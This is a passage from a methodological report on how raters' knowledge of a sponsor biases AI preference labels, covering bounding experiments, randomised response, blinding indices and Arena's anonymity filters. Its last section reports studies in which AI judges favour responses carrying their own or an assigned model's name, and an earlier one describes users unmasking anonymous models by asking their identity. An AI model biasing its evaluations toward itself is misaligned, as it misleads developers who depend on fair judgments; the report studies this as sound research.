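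With 173 raters per group, this interval extends about 1.8 points on each side of the estimate. An observed difference of 0.5 points gives an interval from −1.3 to 2.3, which passes. A difference of 1.5 points gives −0.3 to 3.3, which is neither significantly different from zero nor small enough to pass, so the result is inconclusive. If the true effect is zero, the developer needs 189 raters per group for an 80% chance of passing.

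Woodley and colleagues ran this kind of test on their demand cues, with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations. Their groups of about 250 were rather small for it, so they combined all three experiments, and the effects in both directions passed. That margin is reasonable for a psychology experiment but far too wide for preference labels, because an effect of that size would turn an even split into about 59 to 41.

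A developer could instead derive its margin from the change it would tolerate in the finished model. If it would accept a rise in the pharmacist line from 20% to 25% of answers, the odds can grow by a factor of at most 4/3, so δ must stay below β × ln(4/3). With a β of 1, the margin is about 7 points and requires 34 raters per group. With a β of 0.1, the margin is 0.7 points and requires more than 3,000. Under strong training (low β), few developers could afford enough raters to show that a sponsor effect is negligible by this standard, though they could still find a large effect or set a limit on its size.

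### Setting limits with opposite cues

The disclosure experiment measures only what the name adds, and misses any lean that both groups have picked up from guidelines and corrections. The bounding method of de Quidt and colleagues is meant to put limits on the demand effect from all sources. In their 2026 review, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson recommend such methods where concerns remain after careful design.

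The developer tells one random group of raters, "We expect that raters who see these instructions will choose answers with a referral more often than they normally would." It tells another group that it expects them to choose such answers less often. A third group labels as usual. The wording is not deceptive, because the developer does expect each group to respond to its instructions. Honesty matters for the method as well as for ethics, because raters who are used to misleading instructions may ignore the cues, and the developer then can't use their labels to set limits on the size of the effect.

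Suppose the group told "less" chooses the referral in 46% of mixed pairs, the group told "more" in 57%, and the ordinary group in 55%. Under this method, the undistorted share would lie between 46% and 57%, so ordinary labels could overstate the preference for referrals by up to 9 points or understate it by up to 2. Sampling error widens these limits.

The limits hold only if raters, on the whole, move the way the cue points. The cue must also be at least as convincing as whatever raters already believe about the client. In the model that de Quidt and colleagues use, a rater who has inferred that the client wants caution, and then reads the opposite, ends up with the belief:

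E[h] = (p_L − p_T) / (1 − p_L p_T)

Here p_L is how far she trusts her own inference and p_T is how far she trusts the cue, each from 0 to 1. If p_L is 0.6 and p_T is 0.4, the result is about 0.26. She still thinks the client wants caution, so the lower limit comes from people who still lean toward caution, and it may lie above the undistorted share. If p_T is 0.8 instead, the result is −0.38, so she no longer thinks the client wants caution and the lower limit is valid.

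One sentence on a screen may influence labelers less than six weeks of corrections from a reviewer. The developer can check by asking the group told "less" what they think the client wants. It can also use the stronger request for a favour, but this gives wider limits. De Quidt and colleagues compared both kinds of cue with five earlier studies of the dictator game. Four varied how anonymous people were, and one varied whether a white foreigner was present. Giving changed by about 21% on average in those studies. The stated expectation moved giving by 17%, slightly less than that average, and the favour moved it by 42%. The comparison is loose because anonymity may affect giving for reasons unrelated to pleasing researchers.

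Preference raters are paid to follow the client's specification, so they may read "we expect" as a new guideline. The limits would then measure how well raters follow instructions and could be too wide to be useful.

Reactance can make the limits wrong. Suppose the undistorted share is 50%, and raters told "more" choose the referral 58% of the time. Of those told "less", four in five comply and choose it 46% of the time. The remaining fifth think it irresponsible to discourage referrals, and choose them 80% of the time. Together, the raters told "less" choose the referral 0.8 × 46 + 0.2 × 80 = 52.8% of the time. The method would then place the undistorted share between 52.8% and 58%, a range that excludes the true value of 50%.

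Group averages can hide defiers, people who would do the opposite of what a default suggests. *Counting Defiers* (2024) examines an experiment on defaults in which 50 of 61 people agreed when the default encouraged it, compared with 23 of 54 when it didn't. The average effect was clearly positive, yet the data are consistent with up to 30% of the 115 people being defiers.

In the experiment where people did the same task twice, de Quidt and colleagues treated the cue as reversed for the few defiers, who had moved against it, and recalculated the limits, which hardly changed. This correction is less reliable for choices between A and B, because chance can make a rater look like a defier. If a rater labels two batches of 50 close pairs and their true rate of choosing the response the request favors rises by 4 percentage points, they will still appear to move the wrong way about 30% of the time.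 Asking raters how they felt about the request may be a better way to identify defiers than looking at their labels.

### Judgments raters would rather not own

Neither method reveals bias unrelated to the client. If raters in every group mark an ethnic joke as offensive to avoid looking prejudiced, all the groups will be wrong by the same amount. To measure this social desirability bias, a developer has to let some raters answer in a way that nobody can trace to them.

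Randomised response does this with a die. EGAP describes its use in Nigeria, where researchers asked people whether they had known any militants. Respondents rolled the die where the interviewer couldn't see it. They answered "no" if they rolled a 1, "yes" if they rolled a 6, and truthfully otherwise. The interviewer therefore couldn't tell whether someone said "yes" because it was true or because they had rolled a 6.

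A rater judging the joke could follow the same rule, saying "offensive" on a 6 and "not offensive" on a 1. If π is the share of honest "offensive" judgments and λ is the share the developer records, then:

λ = 1/6 + (4/6)π, so π = (λ − 1/6) / (4/6)

If 50% of the recorded answers are "offensive", the honest share is also 50%. If 40% are, the honest share is 35%. The developer can compare this estimate with the labels from a randomly chosen group of raters who answered directly. The difference is the bias if raters trusted the die and followed the rule.

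Protecting raters' privacy makes the estimate less precise, because a third of the answers carry no information and dividing by 4/6 magnifies the random error in the rest. The variance of the estimate is λ(1 − λ) / [n(4/6)²], which at an even split is 2.25 times the variance from direct answers. Detecting a move from 50% to 53% would take about 9,800 independent labels per group instead of 4,350. With 50 labels per rater and a ρ of 0.02, the number of raters would rise proportionally less, from 173 to about 280, because the die also makes each rater's labels less alike.

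EGAP notes that respondents may still doubt that their answers are anonymous. Raters have more reason to doubt it because the platform records everything they click, so they should roll a physical die. Some may also refuse to call a harmless joke offensive just because they rolled a 6. The resulting labels are better suited to measurement than to training.

A list experiment could also hide individual choices. Raters would report only how many times they preferred the tamer response, either in four ordinary pairs or in the same four plus a sensitive fifth. If raters split evenly on each ordinary pair and their choices are independent across pairs, this method needs about 18 times as many raters as asking directly to reach the same precision. A count of zero or of every pair would also still reveal that rater's choices.

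A cheaper option may be to vary the paired responses in more than one way. EGAP suggests that people find it easier to reveal an awkward preference when the two options differ in several ways. If the responses also vary at random in length, tone and layout, a rater can choose the one without a warning and tell herself, or her reviewer, that it was clearer. The developer can still estimate the effect of the warning by averaging over many pairs.

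### What existing labels can show

Some developers will want to look at their existing data before paying for an experiment. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's plan for auditing labels for the effects of stress is a useful model. They can't observe raters' stress directly, so they use stand-ins, such as the share of distressing prompts a rater has recently seen, the length of her sessions and the gaps between her judgments. They also look for change points, dates on which the pattern of labels suddenly shifts, especially around new guidelines, new model versions and changes in a vendor's policy.

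They state in advance that their hypothesis is weaker if labels stay stable once the analysis accounts for topic, model version and guidelines, and stronger if a drift remains after these adjustments and tracks the proxies for stress. They also say which of their predictions outsiders can't test because developers hold the necessary records. A developer auditing itself has those records, including who labelled what and when.

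For a sponsor effect, the obvious change point is the day raters learned the client's name, perhaps from a news report or an email. If knowing the name affects their choices, the choice rate for features associated with the company should shift on that day, mainly in close pairs and only among raters who learned the name.

Suppose one vendor's raters learned the name in week four, and their rate of choosing cautious answers rose from 52% to 56%. At a second vendor, where nobody learned it, the rate rose from 51% to 53%. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves 2 percentage points that may be due to the name. This assumes that the two rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if only one vendor updated its training that month.

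Other things can change at the same time. A new model version alters the responses, a new batch alters the prompts, and raters leave and join. The developer can account for turnover by following only the raters who stayed, but the ones who left may be those who dislike the client. The developer can also mix a fixed set of pairs into the work every week. If raters' choices on those pairs shift, changes in the prompts or responses can't be the cause.

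Comparing two vendors at a single point in time is weaker still, because their raters may differ in country, pay, training and experience as well as in what they know about the client. With a million labels, a developer could measure the gap between the vendors very precisely and still not know which of these differences caused it.

A developer can also examine its models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot study of three versions of the open model Tulu 3, saved after successive training stages. Each version would answer the same 200 prompts five times, and the researchers would first check that they could measure the chosen features reliably. A developer could similarly count referrals to pharmacists before and after training on preference labels. A jump would show that this stage made the model more cautious, but raters who honestly preferred caution would produce the same jump.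 Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge a similar limit in their pilot and say that tracing a pattern to raters requires data on the raters or a controlled experiment.

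## Do blinding and neutral sponsorship protect the labels?

If raters choose differently when they know who is paying, the obvious remedy is to hide the sponsor's name. How well this works depends on what else raters know, because they can still work out what a sponsor wants without knowing its name. Hiding which model wrote a response doesn't hide the sponsor, so raters may still know who is paying.

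### Four things a developer can hide

| What raters don't learn | How a developer hides it | What this removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor | A vendor recruits and pays raters in its own name, and no advertisement, contract or guideline mentions the developer | The effect of the name on choices and on who signs up | Guesses about the client, cues in guidelines and corrections, and the wish to look good |
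| The maker of each response | The screen shows both responses at once, without names and in random positions | The advantage that a company's reputation gives its response | Guesses about the sponsor's taste, and recognition by style |
| The purpose | The task text doesn't mention training | Reminders that could make raters try to teach the AI | What contractors already assume, and habits from earlier projects |
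| The result hoped for | Prompts cover many subjects, and guidelines warn equally against opposite faults | Demand cues in the task | Guesses based on the sponsor's reputation, and the wish to look good |

A "blind" comparison of AI models usually means that raters can't see which model wrote which response. A rater who knows the sponsor can still guess its taste. If the rater comparing the two ibuprofen answers knows that a company with a reputation for caution is paying her, she can pick out the cautious answer without knowing which model wrote it. Hiding the name also achieves very little when the same model wrote both answers, as is usual in training, because the model's reputation mostly cancels out.

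Developers can leave a task's purpose out of its description, but it is hard to keep contractors from learning it. If raters form lasting habits, as the ultimatum game players did, removing the purpose partway through a project may also be too late to change how they label.

A developer can't easily hide the result it hopes for, because the purpose of its guidelines is to tell raters what it wants. It can still avoid hinting at more than the guidelines require, for instance by pairing each example of a reckless medical answer with a uselessly timid one. It can also borrow from double-blind drug trials, in which the doctors who assess patients don't know who received the drug. The reviewers who correct raters would know the guidelines but not which features the developer was studying, so they couldn't pass on what it hoped to find.

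### How a public comparison site keeps models anonymous

Arena depends on hiding each model's maker until people have voted. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count, and the site picks new anonymous models after each vote, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. Visitors can also compare two named models of their choice, but votes on those comparisons don't affect the rankings.

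A visitor might try to get round the blinding by asking the models who they are. In research for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), this question helped link 64 unreleased models to ten developers, although another 14 models remained unidentified. The researchers asked it partly to keep their own votes out of the rankings, because the site discards votes in which a model reveals its identity.

According to the *Leaderboard Changelog* of LMArena, now called Arena, in July 2025 the site was using a language model to find conversations in which the user directly tried to extract details about a model, for example by asking its name. The site dropped those conversations and others associated with them. This filter flagged less than 4% of votes. The changelog also reports that in January 2026 the site began applying this and other filters more consistently, and the rankings hardly changed. This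 suggests that leaked names weren't distorting the rankings much, at least among the votes the new process removed.

The filter can't detect a voter who recognises a favourite chatbot by how it lays out an answer. Arena also removes votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, but this second filter targets arbitrary voting and might miss someone who only leans towards one company.

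In 2026, Arena found an advantage linked to a model's maker even though the names were hidden. Since March, the site had been turning 10% of its one-to-one chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Models did better if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena doesn't explain why. Visitors may have recognised the company's style and stayed loyal to it, which would be a failure of blinding. The advantage could also arise without such a failure, if visitors had chosen the company because they liked how its models write, or if a model continues more smoothly from a related model's replies.

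Arena corrected the rankings by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model. In the notation used for the sponsor's wishes, it would look like this:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ(o_A − o_B))

Here o is 1 if a response comes from the same company as the earlier replies and 0 otherwise, and γ is the size of the advantage. Arena can estimate γ because the same model sometimes follows its own company's replies and sometimes follows another company's. A developer can't remove a sponsor effect the same way, even though δ(s_A − s_B) has the same form, because whether a response mentions a pharmacist doesn't depend on who the sponsor is. The developer can't separate raters' wish to please from their honest liking for that line unless it varies what they know about the sponsor.

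### Can anyone recognise a model by its style?

Software can identify which model wrote a response. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each of five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. It identified the source of new responses 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. In a separate test with four small open models, accuracy was 96.3%. Limiting these models to one paragraph of at most 100 words reduced accuracy only to 93.0%, and making them write in plain text reduced it to 91.4%.

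Rewriting the responses makes it harder to tell which model wrote them, but doesn't make them anonymous. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) used a simple classifier that told apart models from eight families with 81% accuracy. They then had a language model paraphrase every response, and they cut words from the beginning and end and removed formatting, capital letters and punctuation. The classifier was still right 56% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Closely related models were much harder to tell apart. Accuracy for pairs within the Llama family was between 61% and 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

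The newest language models can often tell which company's model wrote a text, without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed them stories, news articles and opinion pieces, one at a time, by 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight companies, they were right at most 35% of the time, and they usually attributed texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Short chatbot answers might be harder to identify.

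Whether human raters can do the same is unclear. A limited search found no study in which people tried to name the specific model, and studies of whether people can tell AI writing from human writing disagree. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of news texts and couldn't reliably tell the difference. Expert raters in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) were right 87.6% of the time on average, across about 9,000 examples. Contractors who read chatbot responses all day may be more like the experts, but long sessions could make them less accurate, since accuracy in *Can Humans Tell?* fell after about 30 texts.

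Recognising the source doesn't necessarily change a rating. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), people could tell therapists' answers from AI answers well above chance, but those who could tell them apart didn't rate the answers significantly differently. When Parshakov and colleagues told people the source, their preference for AI answers shrank. Being told the source may therefore affect ratings more than guessing it, although the two studies differed in other ways.

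### Checking whether the blinding worked

A developer can ask raters, after their last pair, to guess what it hid. Bang's blinding index, which the biostatistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed for clinical trials in 2004, turns the guesses into a number:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all raters

Suppose 100 raters compare responses from a developer's model and a competitor's, with the names hidden. When asked which response came from the developer's model, 60 answer correctly, 20 answer wrongly and 20 are unsure. The index is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.40. It would be 1 if everyone guessed correctly, −1 if everyone guessed wrongly, and about 0 if everyone guessed at random. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.56, which excludes 0, so the raters did better than random guessing even though the names were hidden.

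The index also gives a rough estimate of how much bias remains after blinding. Suppose a company's name would turn an even split into about 72 to 28, as the interviewer's claim did in Bangalore, and raters act on a guess as strongly as if someone had told them the name. The 60 who guess correctly favour the company's response, the 20 who guess wrongly favour the competitor's by the same amount, and the other 20 split evenly, so the result is about 59 to 41. Under these assumptions, the remaining shift on an even pair is the full shift multiplied by the index, so here the blinding removes 60% of the effect.

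The formula needs adjusting when raters choose from more than two candidates, as they would if asked which of five companies is the sponsor. Random guessers would then be right 20% of the time and wrong 80% of the time. Their index would be −0.60, although they know nothing. With K candidates, each wrong guess should count for only 1/(K − 1) of a correct one:

adjusted index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses / (K − 1)) / all raters

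Random guessing among five companies now gives (20 − 80/4) / 100 = 0, as it should. The raters who were right 60 times, wrong 20 times and unsure 20 times would score (60 − 20/4) / 100 = 0.55. Their score is higher than before because a guess is less likely to be right by luck with five companies.

Even the adjusted index assumes that uninformed raters are equally likely to pick each company. If 50 of 100 uninformed raters pick OpenAI because it's famous and the rest pick other companies, an OpenAI project will score (50 − 50/4) / 100 = 0.375 without any leak. The developer can check this by giving the same list to raters on another client's project. If they pick OpenAI just as often, its fame probably explains the apparent failure of blinding.

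A low index doesn't show that the labels are free of sponsor effects either. If all 100 raters wrongly believe they are working for the same cautious company, the adjusted index is −0.25 and none of them has identified the real sponsor. But they may all be leaning towards caution to please that company. The developer therefore needs to check which companies raters named as well as how often they were right.

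Raters who are asked to guess which company made a response may also assume that the one they preferred came from the more famous company. If that company's model is better, they will often be right without having recognised anything. Asking them to guess before they choose would make them think about the maker while choosing. A separate group could guess instead, using pairs of similar quality.

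### What takes the place of the developer's name?

Someone has to recruit and pay the raters, so a developer that hides its name needs to use another. A neutral sponsor collects labels under its own name and has no evident stake in the answers.

A data vendor is the easiest neutral sponsor to use because many raters already deal only with the vendor. The recruitment advertisement and labelling screen can show the vendor's name instead of the developer's, so that raters don't respond to the developer's reputation. But the vendor wants its client to accept the labels, and raters want the vendor to keep giving them work. A rater who never learns the client's name may therefore still try to satisfy a reviewer who is trying to satisfy the client.

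A university has no obvious reason to care how cautious a company's chatbot is, and Leeper and Thorson found no evidence that naming a university as the sponsor affected the quality of survey responses. But raters can still use a university's name to interpret the task, as the students who wrote about mass murderers did with the institutes' letterheads. Raters who believe they are working for a medical school might take "better" to mean "closer to medical advice" and choose the ibuprofen answer that mentions a pharmacist.

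Naming a university as the sponsor would also affect which raters take part. Suppose half of the people invited trust experts, and 60% of them would choose the cautious answer, compared with 40% of the others. If 45% of those who trust experts accept the invitation and 35% of the others do, about 51% of the recruits will favour caution, compared with 50% of everyone invited. This selection effect is small, but it would grow if trust in experts were more closely tied to either caution or willingness to take part.

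The university would have to actually run the project. If the developer wrote the guidelines, chose the raters and owned the results, putting a university's name on the screen would mislead raters about whom they were working for.

Developers could also share a pool of labels that no single company commissioned. One example is PRISM, the public dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues checked for inconsistent scores. Academic researchers led the project, and participants rated responses from many companies' models, so they had no single developer to please. They could still have tried to look good or to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

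A pool like this can't replace a developer's own labels, because it has no judgments of a new model's responses and doesn't follow the developer's guidelines. It could also spread a distortion more widely. If its raters are more cautious because academics are asking, every model trained on the pool may learn that caution, and comparing those models with one another wouldn't reveal it.

Arena, which ranks AI models by votes, isn't independent of the companies behind them, because it sells evaluations to AI developers and other customers. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site tests developers' unreleased models anonymously, shares the results with them privately and gives them conversation data to help improve the models. Anonymity gives voters no reason to favour one hidden model over another, but someone who knows that developers will use the data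 may still try to teach the models something.

Some projects don't name a sponsor, so raters will probably think of a company they have heard of or one that people in their chat group have mentioned. If half of them think of the same cautious company, the project could have about half the sponsor effect it would have had if it had named that company. The survey in Mexico also suggests that omitting the sponsor isn't neutral, since fewer people finished it with a blank header than with the Mexican university's logo.

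A neutral name therefore replaces one cue with another. It should still help when the developer has a strong reputation and the neutral sponsor has no apparent view on the answers. But the experiments with sponsors' names tested survey answers and participation, not preference labels, so it remains uncertain how well neutral sponsorship would protect the labels.

### What blinding costs

Raters who don't know whose product they are judging may know too little about the people who will use it. The blunt ibuprofen answer could suit an app for pharmacists but be wrong for one aimed at teenagers. The developer can describe the users without naming itself, for instance as adults with no medical training. If the product is unusual, though, an accurate description of its users may reveal the company.

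Blinding also prevents raters from refusing work they would object to, whether because of the company or because it trains AI. A rater who finds out partway through may feel tricked and leave, or stay and take less care. Her labels would also be split between those from before and after she knew. The survey experiments help little in estimating this risk because they lasted only a questionnaire or two.

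A vendor can reduce the risk by saying at the start when it will name the client, though EU data-protection law may not allow it to wait.

A developer that must give its name can still hide the result it hopes for. If it has no preferred answer and really wants to learn which answer about ibuprofen people find more useful, it can tell raters so. Raters may not believe this, especially if reviewers keep correcting them in the same direction.

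### Would AI judges be neutral?

Replacing human raters with an AI judge may not avoid sponsor effects. The judge has no contract to lose or reviewer to impress, but a company's name can sway AI models too.

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 as judges of blog posts. Each model had written one post for each of ten titles. The judges saw the posts without the models' names, with the true names, and with the names swapped in two ways. They chose the best post for each title and separately scored the posts for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

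The name "Claude" generally helped a post, and the name "Gemini" hurt it. Claude chose its own posts 60% of the time when the true names were showing, but 18% of the time when the same posts carried Gemini's name. ChatGPT chose its own posts half the time when there were no names, but only 26% of the time when they carried Gemini's.

The paper reports that false names moved preference votes by up to 50 percentage points and quality scores by up to 12. The largest vote changes it details are closer to 40 or 45 points, and some of its figures contradict each other. For example, it gives Gemini's rate of choosing its own unlabelled posts as 45.3% in one place and 12% in another. The exact sizes are uncertain because there were only 30 posts, but changes this large are hard to dismiss. Quality scores moved less, which suggests that asking about specific qualities may give more stable results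 than asking for an overall favourite.

In a larger study, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) changed which model the AI was told it was. They asked models to pair names such as "GPT" and "Claude" with good and bad words. In its public chat interface, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Claude's in 90% of its answers, where 50% would mean no preference. Through the API, which apparently gave it no clear identity, the figure was 51%. When the researchers added a line telling the model it was ChatGPT, the figure rose to 91%. When they told it that it was Claude, it almost always favoured Claude.

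The assigned identity also affected judgments that resemble real decisions. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to assess job candidates who had praised a particular AI model, as well as security software and medical chatbots that ran on one. In 20 of 24 tests, the judge gave a significantly higher rating to the option linked to its assigned identity. GPT-4o rated a medical chatbot's safety at 4.77 when GPT powered it and 4.61 when Gemini did. When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it rated the GPT-powered chatbot 4.57 and the Gemini-powered one 5.12.

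These differences are much smaller than those in the word task, and the judges rated descriptions that named a model rather than comparing unlabelled responses. A developer can avoid this form of the effect by leaving model names out of the prompt and not telling the judge which model it is. The effect matters most when a developer uses its own model to compare that model's responses with a competitor's.

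Leaving out the names may not be enough with newer judges, since Desai and colleagues found that current models can often tell which company's model wrote a text. But those models were asked to identify the source, and a judge asked to choose the better response may not use that ability. Earlier work cited by Lehr and colleagues found that models that recognise their own writing also tend to prefer it. They may prefer it because it is their own, or because it is written in a style they rate highly.

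AI judges have a clear advantage over people because a developer can test them repeatedly without earlier tests affecting later ones. The developer can show a judge the same pair of responses with no names, with the true names and with the names reversed, in a new session each time. Because the responses are identical, any consistent change in the judge's choices must come from the names. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) used reversed labels with both people and AI models, presenting AI-written stories as human and human-written ones as AI.

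This test would miss a bias that the judge learned in training. If its developer trained it on labels from raters who chose cautious answers to please their client, the judge may favour the cautious ibuprofen answer whatever names appear in the prompt. To detect that bias, the developer would have to compare the judge's choices with those of people who did not know what the client wanted.
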